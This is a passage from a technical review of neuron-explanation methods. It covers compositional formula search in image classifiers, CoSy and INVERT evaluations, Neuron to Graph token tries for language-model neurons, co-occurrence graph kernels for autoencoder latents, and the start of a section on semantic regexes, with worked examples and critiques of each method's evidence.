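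The main experiment used the last layer of ResNet-18, as Mu and Andreas had done. The table gives averages over units. (La Rosa and colleagues call precision "detection accuracy" and recall "activation coverage".)

| Activations | Precision | Recall | IoU | Units with a default formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 0.5%, original method | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.08 | – |
| Cluster 1 (weakest) | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 93% |
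| Cluster 2 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 37% |
| Cluster 3 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 1% |
| Cluster 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Cluster 5 (strongest) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0% |

Cluster 1 has the highest IoU, but its formulas are the least informative. Most are unions of common colours, such as black OR blue OR grey, and a few of them recur across many units. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, they got such formulas in every cluster. The search evidently returns them when activations have no relation to the concepts, so the researchers call them default labels and describe the range as unspecialized. Their IoU is high because common colours occur in nearly every picture. The average IoU over the five clusters, 0.15, therefore does not show an improvement on the original 0.08.

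Clusters 3 to 5 almost never had default formulas, so the original method leaves out informative activations. In many units the formulas became more specific as activations rose. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets, and to more specific kinds of street scene at higher activations. La Rosa and colleagues call this progressive specialization. They add that weaker activations often surround the object that causes the strongest ones. The method itself may cause part of that pattern, because it enlarges a coarse activation map to the size of the picture, which creates intermediate values around each peak.

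Other units responded to different things at different activation strengths. The formulas for unit 368 included windmills, closets and amusement parks in different intervals, and a formula for the top interval alone would miss most of this variation. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full range, compared with Mu and Andreas's 31% for the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective. They also used a stricter standard, counting a unit as polysemantic if any of the five intervals had an unrelated formula.

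ResNet-18 applies a ReLU in this layer, so its activations are never negative. La Rosa and colleagues also studied a layer of DenseNet-161 that has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative. The uninformative interval in that layer was the middle one, Cluster 3, which contains the values near zero. It had default formulas in 95% of units, compared with 5% for each of the most negative and most positive clusters. A strongly negative activation can therefore be as specific as a strongly positive one, and a threshold that keeps only high values would miss it.

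Some tests count any activation above zero as firing, as Feldhus and Kopf do for language models. If language-model neurons resemble the ResNet-18 units, such a test includes many weak activations that no formula describes well, so a good explanation of the stronger activations will seem to have poor recall.

### Formulas that beam search misses

A low IoU could also mean that beam search discarded the right formula early. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* presents a search that always returns the formula with the highest IoU among those in which each concept appears only once and each new concept attaches to the whole formula so far. Beam search has the second limit too, so neither search can produce (A AND B) OR (C AND D).

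The algorithm avoids computing most IoUs by working out the range in which each must lie. It separates positions that have exactly one labelled concept from positions that have two or more. For a formula $L$ and a unit that fires at $N$ positions,

$$\text{IoU}(L) = \frac{I_1 + I_{2+}}{N + E_1 + E_{2+}}$$

Here $I$ counts hits, $E$ counts false alarms, and the subscripts give the number of concepts labelled at the position. The score is the same as before. When the search adds a concept to a formula, the two can't both be true at a position with only one concept, so OR adds their counts, AND gives zero, and AND NOT keeps the formula's count. The algorithm can calculate these results exactly without going back to the images. At a position with several concepts, the formula and the new concept may overlap fully, partly or not at all, so the algorithm calculates only a minimum and a maximum.

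In an invented example, a unit fires at 100 positions, and two concepts have these counts:

| Concept | $I_1$ | $I_{2+}$ | $E_1$ | $E_{2+}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For A OR B, $I_1$ is exactly 30 and $E_1$ is exactly 40. $I_{2+}$ is between 15 (if all of B's hits are also A's) and 25 (if none are). Similarly, $E_{2+}$ is between 20 and 30. The IoU is at most $(30+25)/(100+40+20) = 0.34$ and at least $(30+15)/(100+40+30) = 0.26$. If some other formula is certain to reach 0.35, A OR B can't be the best.

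A formula with a low IoU might still improve when another concept is added. The algorithm therefore also calculates an upper limit on the IoU the formula could reach with more concepts, assuming that each added concept contributes as much as any concept in the inventory could. If this limit is no higher than the best IoU found so far, the algorithm drops the formula and all its extensions. It works through the most promising candidates first and stops when no remaining candidate could beat the best one found. Because the limit never underestimates the IoU a formula could reach, the algorithm can't discard the best formula.

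Testing every formula of up to three of the Broden dataset's 1,198 concepts would take an estimated 400 million hours. The new algorithm took about 1.6 hours per unit on ResNet-18, roughly as long as the original beam search on the same machine. It estimated the IoU of about 100 million formulas per unit but computed the exact IoU of only 47 on average.

The study compared the results with those of a beam search that keeps five candidates at each step. The last two columns cover only the units where the two searches disagreed.

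| Model | Units where beam search was not optimal | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The percentages include some ties, in which the two formulas have the same IoU but connect the concepts differently. Without the ties, beam search got a lower IoU in about 7%, 23% and 28% of units. The average differences of 0.002 to 0.004 are about a tenth or less of the 0.04 that Mu and Andreas gained by going from one concept to ten. So poor searching is not the main reason that formulas fit these units badly, at least for formulas of up to three concepts. Longer formulas give beam search more chances to miss the best formula, though Mu and Andreas kept ten candidates rather than five, which should help.

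These errors occurred with Broden, in which many concepts overlap. If concepts never overlap, AND always gives an empty result and AND NOT never removes anything, so the search only has to choose which concepts to join with OR. When beam search failed, the better formula often contained AND or AND NOT.

Formulas with tied IoU can make different predictions about new inputs, and the original images can't show which is right. For one unit, beam search returned (ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room, and the optimal search returned (flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit. Both have the same IoU because the dataset has no picture of a ball pit in a dining room. The first formula predicts that the unit would stay inactive on such a picture, and the second predicts that it would fire.

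### Images generated from an explanation

*CoSy* tests explanations of image units on new pictures from an image generator, which can supply examples that a dataset lacks. It puts the explanation into a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the concept, and uses the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL to make 50 pictures. It then compares the unit's average activation on each picture with its average activation on control images from the validation set of the data that the unit's model learned from.

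*CoSy* summarises the comparison in two numbers. Let $b_1, \dots, b_m$ be the activations on the generated images and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ those on the control images. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a_i, b_j) \text{ with } a_i < b_j}{m\,n}, \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{s_a}$$

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random control image does, so 0.5 means that the explanation is no better than chance. The MAD (mean activation difference) is the difference between the unit's average activations on generated and control images, divided by the standard deviation $s_a$ of the control activations. Unlike the AUC, it measures how much stronger the response is.

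To check the procedure, the researchers applied it to the output units of four classifiers, where the correct label is the name of the class. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while random labels averaged 0.44 to 0.49. The units responded slightly more strongly to generated images than to real photographs of the same class.

The benchmark then compared three methods on 50 units from each of six models. MILAN writes descriptions with an image-captioning model. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to pick a word from a list of about 20,000. INVERT, introduced in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023), can build logical formulas from labelled concepts.

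| Model and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

These average AUCs show that a concept chosen on one set of images can predict responses to new ones. But the researchers limited INVERT to one concept per unit and did not score Mu and Andreas's method, so the benchmark has no results for formulas with AND, OR or NOT. It doesn't show whether the extra parts of a formula help predict responses to new images. INVERT's lead in AUC may also come partly from choosing concepts by their AUC. CLIP-Dissect did better than INVERT on MAD for all four convolutional networks.

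This test shows whether a unit responds where the explanation applies, but not whether the explanation covers everything the unit responds to. If a unit fires on dogs and on fire escapes, the label "dog" can get a perfect AUC, because "fire escape" is never in the prompt. A high score for a polysemantic unit therefore means that the label names one of its meanings.

The procedure could be adapted to formulas. For cradle OR autobus OR fire escape, one would generate a set of pictures for each object and score each set separately, which would show whether any object had entered the formula by chance. For (water OR river) AND NOT blue, one would need pictures of blue water and of water in other colours, and the unit should respond only to the water that isn't blue. Abstract explanations would remain difficult, since the generator may be unable to draw something like "white objects". Scores in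 *CoSy* were also lower for units in earlier layers, which tend to detect simpler visual patterns that are hard to put into words.

### Formula search in transformers

Two of the models in the *CoSy* benchmark, ViT-B/16 and DINO ViT-S/8, are vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens. Bykov and colleagues also tested longer formulas on ViT-B/16. Their units were entries in the vector for the CLS token, an extra token used for classification, rather than hidden units of a feed-forward block.

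INVERT uses beam search, like Mu and Andreas's method, but it picks the formula with the highest AUC instead of the highest IoU. AUC is based on ranking, so it needs no firing threshold, and the concepts only have to be labelled for whole pictures. Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet pictures, and their concepts were 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories such as "truck". They explained 50 random units in ViT-B/16 and in each of three convolutional networks, with formulas of one to five concepts.

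In all four models, the AUC was generally highest for a single class. Longer formulas helped only when the researchers required the explanation to apply to a minimum share of the pictures, such as 0.5% or 1%. Missed firings don't directly lower an AUC, so a narrow label for the concept that the unit ranks highest usually scores highest. They do lower an IoU, so the search can improve that score by adding further concepts with OR. The number of meanings in a unit's description therefore depends partly on the score, and the short formulas for ViT-B/16 don't show that its units have only one meaning.

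A formula can also have a high AUC but many false alarms when its concept is rare. For one ResNet-18 unit, the formula "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96. The formula covers three classes, or 150 of the 50,000 pictures. An AUC of 0.96 means that, on average, 4% of the other 49,850 pictures, or about 2,000, activate the unit more than a random picture from these classes does. Most of the unit's strongest activations could therefore come from pictures the formula doesn't cover.

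Bykov and colleagues report a p-value for each explanation to guard against chance matches. However, the test assumes that the concept was chosen in advance, whereas INVERT picks the best of many. With 1,473 concepts, about seven would reach a p-value below 0.005 for a unit with random activations. The researchers would need to either correct the p-values for this or test the chosen formula on pictures that the search had not used.

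None of these studies ran formula search on a transformer language model. That would require concept labels for every token instead of every sentence pair. Software can label words and parts of speech, but people or another model would have to label meanings such as "legal text" or "sarcasm". Labelling a million tokens with 1,000 concepts takes a billion yes-or-no judgements.

Some evidence from images suggests that a model can label concepts in place of people. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced human outlines of concepts with those of a segmentation model, which marks the image regions that match any words the user supplies. On the 512 units of a ResNet-18 layer, the average IoU for the strongest activations was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones. For the weakest activations, it was 0.212 and 0.219.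 The slightly higher score for the strongest activations doesn't make those formulas more correct, since a unit's activations may match the segmentation model's mistakes. Still, the scores were similar without human labels, and a language model might label tokens in a similar way.

The threshold would also have to suit the type of neuron. A GeLU neuron's activation never falls below about −0.17, so one threshold for high values may be enough. Gated neurons can have large activations of either sign. If they behave like the DenseNet-161 units, each would need one formula for strongly positive activations and another for strongly negative ones. INVERT's ranking needs no threshold, but it would still leave the strongly negative activations unexplained, because INVERT searches only for concepts that raise the activation.

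Context is harder to handle because the inventory would need concepts such as "the previous token is *don't*". Covering 2,000 words at each of the ten preceding positions would take 20,000 concepts, which allow about 72 trillion three-concept formulas, compared with 12 billion in Mu and Andreas's image study. A neuron may also depend on a word hundreds of tokens earlier. A concept such as "this word occurred earlier in the text" would keep the inventory smaller, but it discards word order.

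The optimal search would help less here than it did for images. The algorithm can calculate counts exactly at positions with only one concept, but there would be few of these because nearly every token would have several (its identity, its part of speech, the words before it). *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* names Mu and Andreas's language data as a case where the search slows down for this reason. Beam search would still run, but descriptions that depend on context need AND, and the formulas it missed often contained AND or AND NOT.

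## Token-pattern graphs built by changing the input

Formula search would need a ready-made list of contexts to describe a language model's neurons. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) take the contexts from the text itself. They start with passages that strongly activate a neuron in a transformer language model, delete and replace words, and record how the activation changes. The words that matter to the activation go into a neuron graph, whose paths are the sequences of tokens on which the neuron should fire. The finished graph can predict the neuron's activation on every token of a new text.

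The model in question is small. It has six layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 18,432 in total, and Garde, Kran and Barez (2023) list it with about 42 million parameters in the documentation of *DeepDecipher*, a tool for browsing neurons. Its activation function, SoLU (softmax linear unit), makes neurons in the same layer compete:

$$a_j = z_j \cdot \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_j$ is neuron $j$'s weighted sum plus bias, and the denominator sums over all neurons in the layer. The fraction is close to 1 only if $z_j$ is well above the others, so few neurons can fire strongly at once. This pushes each neuron towards a single meaning. Foote and colleagues chose the model for that reason, and they expect their graphs to capture less in models with ordinary activation functions, where more neurons are polysemantic.

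The passages come from Neuroscope, a public website by Nanda. For each neuron, it shows the 20 training texts with the strongest activations. Each text is 1,024 tokens long.

### From a text to a path

For each text, the method finds the token with the highest activation, here called the activating token. It drops everything after this token, because the model reads from left to right and later tokens can't affect the activation. It also drops the earlier tokens, then puts them back one at a time, nearest first, until the activation is at least half its value in the full text. A text of 1,024 tokens can shrink to two or three.

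Some of the remaining context may still be irrelevant. The method therefore replaces each token in turn with a padding token, an empty placeholder, and measures how much of the activation disappears. An earlier version of the paper, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), defines the importance of a token as

$$1 - \frac{a_{\text{masked}}}{a_{\text{original}}}$$

If masking a token cuts the activation from 8 to 0.8, the token has an importance of 0.9. If the activation only falls to 7.2, the importance is 0.1. The formula printed in the later paper instead divides the original activation by the masked one, which would give −9 and about −0.1. This is very probably a misprint, because according to the paper's text, a token matters if the activation is much lower without it. In the earlier version, a token counts as important if its importance is above 0.75, meaning that masking it removes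 more than three quarters of the activation.

Ten or twenty texts can't include every context that activates the neuron, so the method makes more texts. DistilBERT, a small language model that uses the words on both sides of a gap, suggests likely replacements for each important context token. The method runs each new text through the model under study and keeps it if the activation is more than half of its value before the replacement. The activating token is never replaced, so a graph can include new contexts for "stop", but it can't show that the neuron also fires on "halt" unless "halt" was the activating token in one of the original texts.

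The results go into a trie, a tree in which sequences that start the same way share a branch. The trie runs backwards through the text, with the activating tokens at the first level, the tokens directly before them at the second, and so on. Unimportant tokens become wildcards that each match any one token. The end of each path stores the activation for that context, divided by the neuron's highest activation in the training data.

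To predict the activation on a token, the method looks up the token at the first level of the trie, then follows matching branches back through the text one token at a time. The prediction is the activation stored at the end of the matching path, or 0 if no path matches. When several paths match, the later paper uses the highest stored activation, and the earlier version uses the one from the longest path.

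### A small trie

Suppose that a neuron's highest activation in the training data is 10, and that the method starts from three invented sentences, with each word counting as one token:

- "The coach said don't ever stop"
- "This machine won't stop"
- "They sat on the river bank"

In the first sentence, the neuron's activation on "stop" is 8. It is 0.5 when the input is "stop" alone, 1 when it is "ever stop" and 7 when it is "don't ever stop". Since 7 is more than half of 8, the pruning ends there. Masking "don't" reduces the activation from 7 to 0.7, so its importance is 0.90. Masking "ever" reduces it only to 6.3, so its importance is 0.10. "Don't" therefore stays in the path and "ever" becomes a wildcard.

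Pruning shortens the other two sentences to "won't stop", with an activation of 9, and "river bank", with 6. Both context words turn out to be important. DistilBERT then suggests "can't" and "should" in place of "won't". The neuron has an activation of 8 on "can't stop", which the method keeps, and 1 on "should stop", which it discards. The trie now has four paths:

| Activating token | One token before | Two tokens before | Stored activation |
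|---|---|---|---|
| stop | won't | – | 0.9 |
| stop | can't | – | 0.8 |
| stop | any token | don't | 0.7 |
| bank | river | – | 0.6 |

In a fourth sentence, "They don't usually stop here, but we don't stop anywhere," the trie predicts 0.7 at the first "stop" because the preceding word, "usually", matches the wildcard and the word before that is "don't". At the second "stop", the preceding word, "don't", matches only the wildcard, so the word before it would have to be another "don't". It is "we", so the trie predicts 0, although the neuron would probably fire. Every other word gets 0 because it isn't at the trie's first level.

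The miss happens because each wildcard stands for exactly one token, so "don't" must be at the same distance as in the original sentence. When Foote and colleagues draw a graph, they remove the wildcards and merge identical tokens at the same depth, so a reader would see an arrow from "don't" to "stop" with no distance attached. One neuron in layer 4 fires in the phrase "category: reptiles" if "idae" occurs somewhere earlier, as in "Gekkonidae", the scientific name for geckos. Foote and colleagues point out that the drawn graph doesn't show how far back "idae" is. The trie that makes the predictions, however, can only match "idae" at the distances it has stored.

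A trie joins the tokens along each path with AND, and joins the paths with OR. The trie above has the form (A AND B) OR (C AND D), which Mu and Andreas's search could not produce. This form can describe a neuron with two meanings that each depend on their own context. But a trie has no NOT. If a neuron fired on "stop" except after "bus", the trie would need either a separate path for every other preceding word or one path without context, which would wrongly predict that the neuron fires on "stop" after "bus".

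### Scores on other strongly activating texts

Foote and colleagues randomly split each neuron's 20 texts, using ten to build the graph and ten to test it. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. Building graphs for all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours on a single inexpensive graphics processor, or roughly nine seconds per neuron, which is fast enough for whole models. OpenAI later applied the method to sparse autoencoder latents.

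They compared the graphs with two lookup tables built from the same ten texts. The token lookup stores the highest activation seen on each token, regardless of context. The n-gram lookup stores an activation for each token together with the five before it, and predicts firing only if all six match. The table gives averages over the neurons in each layer. The F1 column averages the neurons' individual F1 scores, so readers can't calculate it from the other two columns.

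| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | Token lookup F1 | N-gram lookup F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs have the highest F1 in every layer. In layer 0, the token lookup has high recall (0.89) but low precision (0.45), because it predicts firing wherever a known token appears. The graphs' recall is 0.05 lower, but their precision is 0.22 higher, so the context they store is useful. The n-gram lookup is almost always right when it predicts a firing (0.97 precision), but it finds only 13% of the firings. The graphs' much lower precision means they often leave out context that affects whether the neuron fires.

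F1 falls by almost half between layer 0 and layer 5. In the earlier version, Foote and colleagues tested 50 random neurons per layer and found a similar decline, from 0.74 to 0.42. They attribute the decline to later neurons often responding to more abstract subjects, such as software licensing, whereas neurons in early layers tend to respond to a few specific tokens in narrow contexts. Writers can express an abstract subject with many different words, and ten texts contain only some of them.

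The token lookup helps to separate misses caused by new words from misses caused by context. It can predict a firing only if the same token fired in the ten building texts, and its recall is still 0.81 in layer 5. On average, then, about four fifths of the test firings are on tokens that had already fired in the building texts. The graphs find 68%, so they lose a further 13 points because the right token appeared in a context they didn't include. Their precision also falls by more than their recall between the first layer and the last (0.29 compared with 0.16). The graphs for later layers mostly identify which tokens can make a neuron fire, but not in which contexts they do so.

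One reason is that neurons in later layers depend on more context. For 100 neurons in each layer, Foote and colleagues removed the preceding tokens step by step and tracked the activation. On average, the activation depended on much longer stretches of text in later layers. A single neuron's activation usually changed in jumps, when they removed particular tokens that mattered.

Masking one token at a time may also miss clues whose effects add up. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 9 because three earlier words contribute 3 each. Pruning stops once two of the words are restored, since 6 is more than half of 9. Masking either one then halves the activation from 6 to 3, so each has an importance of 0.5, below the cut-off of 0.75. Both become wildcards, and the graph predicts that the neuron will fire on the activating token in almost any context. If later neurons combine more weak clues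 than early ones, this would reduce precision in the way the table shows, though nobody has measured how often it happens.

The held-out test texts aren't a fair sample of language, because all 20 texts in the set were chosen for activating the neuron more strongly than anything else in the training data. If a neuron has a second meaning that only produces weaker activations, both halves of the set will probably lack it, and the graph can get high recall without capturing it. Foote and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier version that they excluded weaker activations. La Rosa and colleagues found that such activations often had different formulas in image models, so the omission could matter here too.

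Precision could also be much lower on ordinary text, where firings are rarer. Ten test texts contain 10,240 tokens. If a neuron fires on 30 of those tokens, and its graph predicts 24 of the firings along with 16 false ones, precision is 0.60. In the same amount of ordinary text, the neuron might fire 100 times less often. If the graph still made 16 false predictions, precision would be below 0.02. The number of false predictions would probably fall too, since the activating tokens would be less common, but the published scores don't measure by how much.

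The two halves of the set also overlap in wording. In layer 5, the n-gram lookup finds 26% of the firings in the test half, and each of these must repeat a run of six tokens from the texts used to build the graphs. The figure is 13% in layer 0, and Foote and colleagues attribute the rise to the longer and more specific contexts that neurons in later layers need.

### Searching and comparing the graphs

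A program can search graphs more easily than descriptions in ordinary language. For example, it can look for neurons that fire on "everyone" after "except". Foote and colleagues used such searches to find neurons in layer 2 that respond to the syntax of import statements in the programming languages Go and Python, and a neuron in layer 4 that responds to imports of popular Python packages. They suggest that the layer 4 neuron might combine earlier neurons that each respond to a single package. Testing this would require tracing the connections between the layers, which they leave to future work.

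They also searched for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as an activating token. They found a neuron that fires on many apparently unrelated tokens, but only when they belong to a repeated sequence such as "ab … ab". Language models have attention heads, called induction heads, that detect repeated sequences and make the model more likely to continue them as before. The neuron seems to be involved in similar behaviour.

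The graph helped people notice the rule but doesn't contain it. A trie can store that the neuron fires on "b" after an earlier "a b", but it can't represent "the same token as before". It can only list the repeated tokens in the examples it was built from, so it will predict 0 when some other token is repeated. A short rule in words would probably predict this neuron's activations on new text better than its graph does.

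Comparing graphs can also reveal neurons that behave alike. For every pair of neurons, Foote and colleagues measured the overlap in activating tokens and the overlap in context tokens. Both overlaps were above 90% in 60 pairs. One pair, a neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 4, had identical graphs. Close duplicates are rare by this measure, since there are about 170 million possible pairs and 60 pairs can include at most 120 neurons.

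Foote and colleagues offer two possible explanations, superposition and dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step, which rewards a model for keeping important features in more than one place. Superposition fits less well because it would usually give each neuron a different mixture of features, so their graphs would overlap only partly. The comparison is also limited because it uses sets of tokens and ignores which context goes with which activating token, so "river bank" and "blood test" would match "blood bank" and "river test" perfectly. Correlating the activations of each pair of neurons on ordinary text would test more directly whether they behave alike.

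### Whether unconnected parts are separate meanings

Some graphs have separate parts that share no tokens. Foote and colleagues show one with three such parts. The first covers variations on the Dutch phrase "de betrokken", the second covers variations on the English phrase "a fun, over the top", and the third covers the Swedish phrase "kollegers berättigade". They regard the neuron as polysemantic and write that polysemantic neurons often have unconnected graphs, but they don't count how many neurons do.

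The reading is plausible here, since the three phrases aren't translations of one another and share no obvious subject. In general, though, unconnected parts are weak evidence of separate meanings, because the method joins two parts only if they contain exactly the same token. Suppose a neuron responds to any encouragement to carry on, and its texts include "don't stop" and "never quit". The phrases share no words, so the graph would have two parts for one meaning. The substitution step could join them if DistilBERT suggested "don't quit" and the neuron still fired on it. But this works only for words that DistilBERT suggests, and not at all for phrases in a language it doesn't know.

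The neuron for repeated sequences is a real example of the same difficulty. Its activating tokens look unrelated and its graph contains many subjects, but one rule covers them all. Mu and Andreas found a similar case in their image classifier, where a unit whose formula included cradles, buses and fire escapes turned out to detect vertical rails.

Two parts of the graph can also be connected without sharing a meaning. If a neuron fires on "dog" in "hot dog" and on "tub" in "hot tub", the graph joins the two phrases at "hot", although their meanings have little in common. Common words such as "the" could join almost any phrases if masking these words reduces the activation enough.

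Even with a perfect grouping, someone would have to decide how different two groups must be to count as two meanings. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls a neuron faceted if it fires for several things that share a meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, and polysemantic if it fires for things that don't, such as dice and poetry. The paper describes this distinction as subjective for now. A neuron graph would probably have separate parts in both cases, one for each thing.

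Comparing what each text contributes to the neuron's weighted sum avoids the need for exact token matching. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) multiplies each number in the vector that enters the feed-forward block by the neuron's input weight for it. These products add up to the neuron's weighted sum, apart from the bias, so they show which parts of the input made the neuron respond. Two texts with different words can have similar lists of products, which means they activate the neuron for similar reasons. The method merges texts into clusters until the remaining distances are above 0.5, so "Don't stop" and "never quit" could end up in the same cluster. The number of clusters, and therefore of apparent meanings, depends on this limit.

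New phrases can also be used to test whether the parts of a graph are examples of one meaning or separate meanings. If they are examples of one meaning, a phrase that expresses it in different words should also activate the neuron. Otherwise, only new phrases close to one of the parts should activate it. Foote and colleagues write that using the parts to interpret polysemantic neurons would need more experiments.

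### Co-occurrence graphs for autoencoder latents

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) also represents each unit as a graph of tokens, but it only counts words and doesn't change the input. Its units are 2,048 latents of a GPT-2 Small sparse autoencoder that reads the vectors entering layer 6, not neuron activations. The goal was to find out whether latents whose top tokens look unrelated have similar patterns of words around those tokens.

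Each latent's graph is built from up to 200 positions where its activation was above its own median, with a window of ten tokens around each position. The 30 most frequent tokens in these windows are the nodes. Two nodes are linked if their tokens appear together in at least three windows, and the link's weight is the number of windows they share. Unlike a neuron graph, this graph doesn't record which token the latent fired on or the order of the words. The windows are centred on the firing position, so they also include later tokens, which can't have caused the activation because GPT-2 processes text from left to right.

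The researchers compared graphs using a kernel (a function that gives a similarity score) based on the Weisfeiler–Lehman method. In the standard method, every node starts with a label, such as its token, and in each round it gets a new label that combines its own with those of its neighbours. After three rounds, a label reflects everything within three steps of the node. Two graphs are similar if they have many labels in common.

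Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues changed the labels. A node starts with a number based on how often its token occurs together with the others, $\log(1+c)$, where $c$ is the sum of its co-occurrence counts. They sort these numbers into 64 bins. In each of three rounds, a node's label becomes a weighted average of its neighbours' labels, sorted into bins again. If $n_b$ and $n'_b$ are the numbers of nodes in bin $b$ in the two graphs, the similarity is

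$$\frac{\sum_b n_b\, n'_b}{\sqrt{\sum_b n_b^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b n_b'^{\,2}}}$$

For two graphs with counts of (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) in three bins, this gives a similarity of $3/(\sqrt{5}\sqrt{3})$, or 0.77. The similarity no longer depends on the tokens themselves, so a graph of French words and a graph of Python brackets get a similarity of 1 if their links have the same pattern and weights.

The researchers used these similarities to sort the latents into ten clusters. To judge the clusters, they labelled each latent symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed, whichever character type was most common among its 30 tokens. Purity is the share of latents whose label is the most common one in their cluster. The table shows averages over ten clustering runs. The last column gives the purity of clusters in which alphabetic latents are the largest group, and a dash means there were no such clusters.

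| What the clustering compares | Overall purity | Alphabetic purity |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs, with the kernel | 0.757 | 0.500 |
| Graphs without links | 0.754 | – |
| Graphs with shuffled node labels | 0.768 | 0.584 |
| Decoder vectors | 0.754 | – |
| Tables of co-occurrence counts | 0.769 | 0.729 |
| Sets of top tokens | 0.839 | 0.658 |
| Token counts (histograms) | 0.853 | 0.755 |

A latent's decoder vector is what the latent adds to the autoencoder's reconstruction. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues emphasise that clustering by these vectors produced no alphabetic cluster, while clustering by their graphs did. In the main run, clustering by graphs had an overall purity of 0.760, compared with 0.754 for decoder vectors and 0.854 for token counts.

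The decoder vectors' purity of 0.754 is the lowest possible for this sample. Symbolic latents were the largest group in all ten clusters, so purity equals their share of the sample, and putting every latent in one cluster would give the same score. The kernel's 0.760 exceeds this minimum by about 12 latents out of 2,048. In its one mostly alphabetic cluster, 83 of the 161 latents were alphabetic.

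The other rows offer little support for the kernel. Its purity rose slightly when the researchers shuffled the node labels, so the labels don't seem to add useful information. The links matter, because the alphabetic cluster disappeared without them. But comparing the tables of co-occurrence counts directly, which uses the same links, worked better than the kernel, and counting tokens worked better still.

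Token counts have an advantage in this test because the cluster labels also come from the tokens, but the counts may be good descriptions anyway. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that 76% of the latents in a similar autoencoder, at layer 8 of GPT-2, fire on some single token. A graph of contexts should be more useful for the other 24%, but Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues did not test such latents separately. Their labels also can't show whether the graphs capture more than character type, since English prose and Python keywords both count as alphabetic.

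The text was also artificial. The researchers generated about 79,000 tokens from templates for 13 kinds of text, including code, web addresses, emails and short passages in other languages. They then checked the clusters on generated Python code and found almost the same ones. However, that check reused the similarities from the first set of texts and only removed the latents that didn't qualify on the code. That left 99% of the latents, so the clusters could hardly have changed much.

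Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and don't claim to explain individual latents. Their graphs can't predict activations, because they don't record where in a window the latent fired. The graphs might still help find latents with several meanings. If a latent fired in two unrelated contexts, its graph should contain two groups of tokens with few links between them, and one could read passages from each group. The study compares whole graphs but doesn't look for such groups within them.

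## Multi-part descriptions written by language models

A neuron graph can list the words in a neuron's contexts, but it can't express a general rule such as "any length of time, in text about prison sentences". A language model can, though most methods use it to write only one short description of each unit. Three newer methods also use a language model but require a description with several parts. With semantic regexes, the model writes the description in a formal notation. In PRISM, it labels several groups of texts separately, and in NeuronScope, it splits its description into conditions and revises each one against the neuron's activations.

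### Semantic regexes

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) developed a notation named after regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. They looked through thousands of units on Neuronpedia and added an element whenever they found a recurring pattern that needed one. The notation has three elements that match pieces of text and four modifiers that restrict or combine them.

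| Element or modifier | Notation | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | a colour in a political text, as in "a blue state" |
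| Sequence | `[:lexeme color:][:field color:]` | one element directly before another, as in "the color blue" |
| Alternation | a vertical bar between two elements | either of the two |
| Optionality | `[:field color:]?` | a colour or nothing |

Consider the plain-English label "the word *stop* after *don't* or *won't*, and the word *bank* in texts about rivers". All four words are exact, so each becomes a symbol. "Don't" and "won't" are alternatives, and "stop" follows them in sequence. "Bank" gets a context, because the river can be anywhere in the text. Another alternation joins the two halves:

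`(([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:])|@{:context rivers:}([:symbol bank:])`

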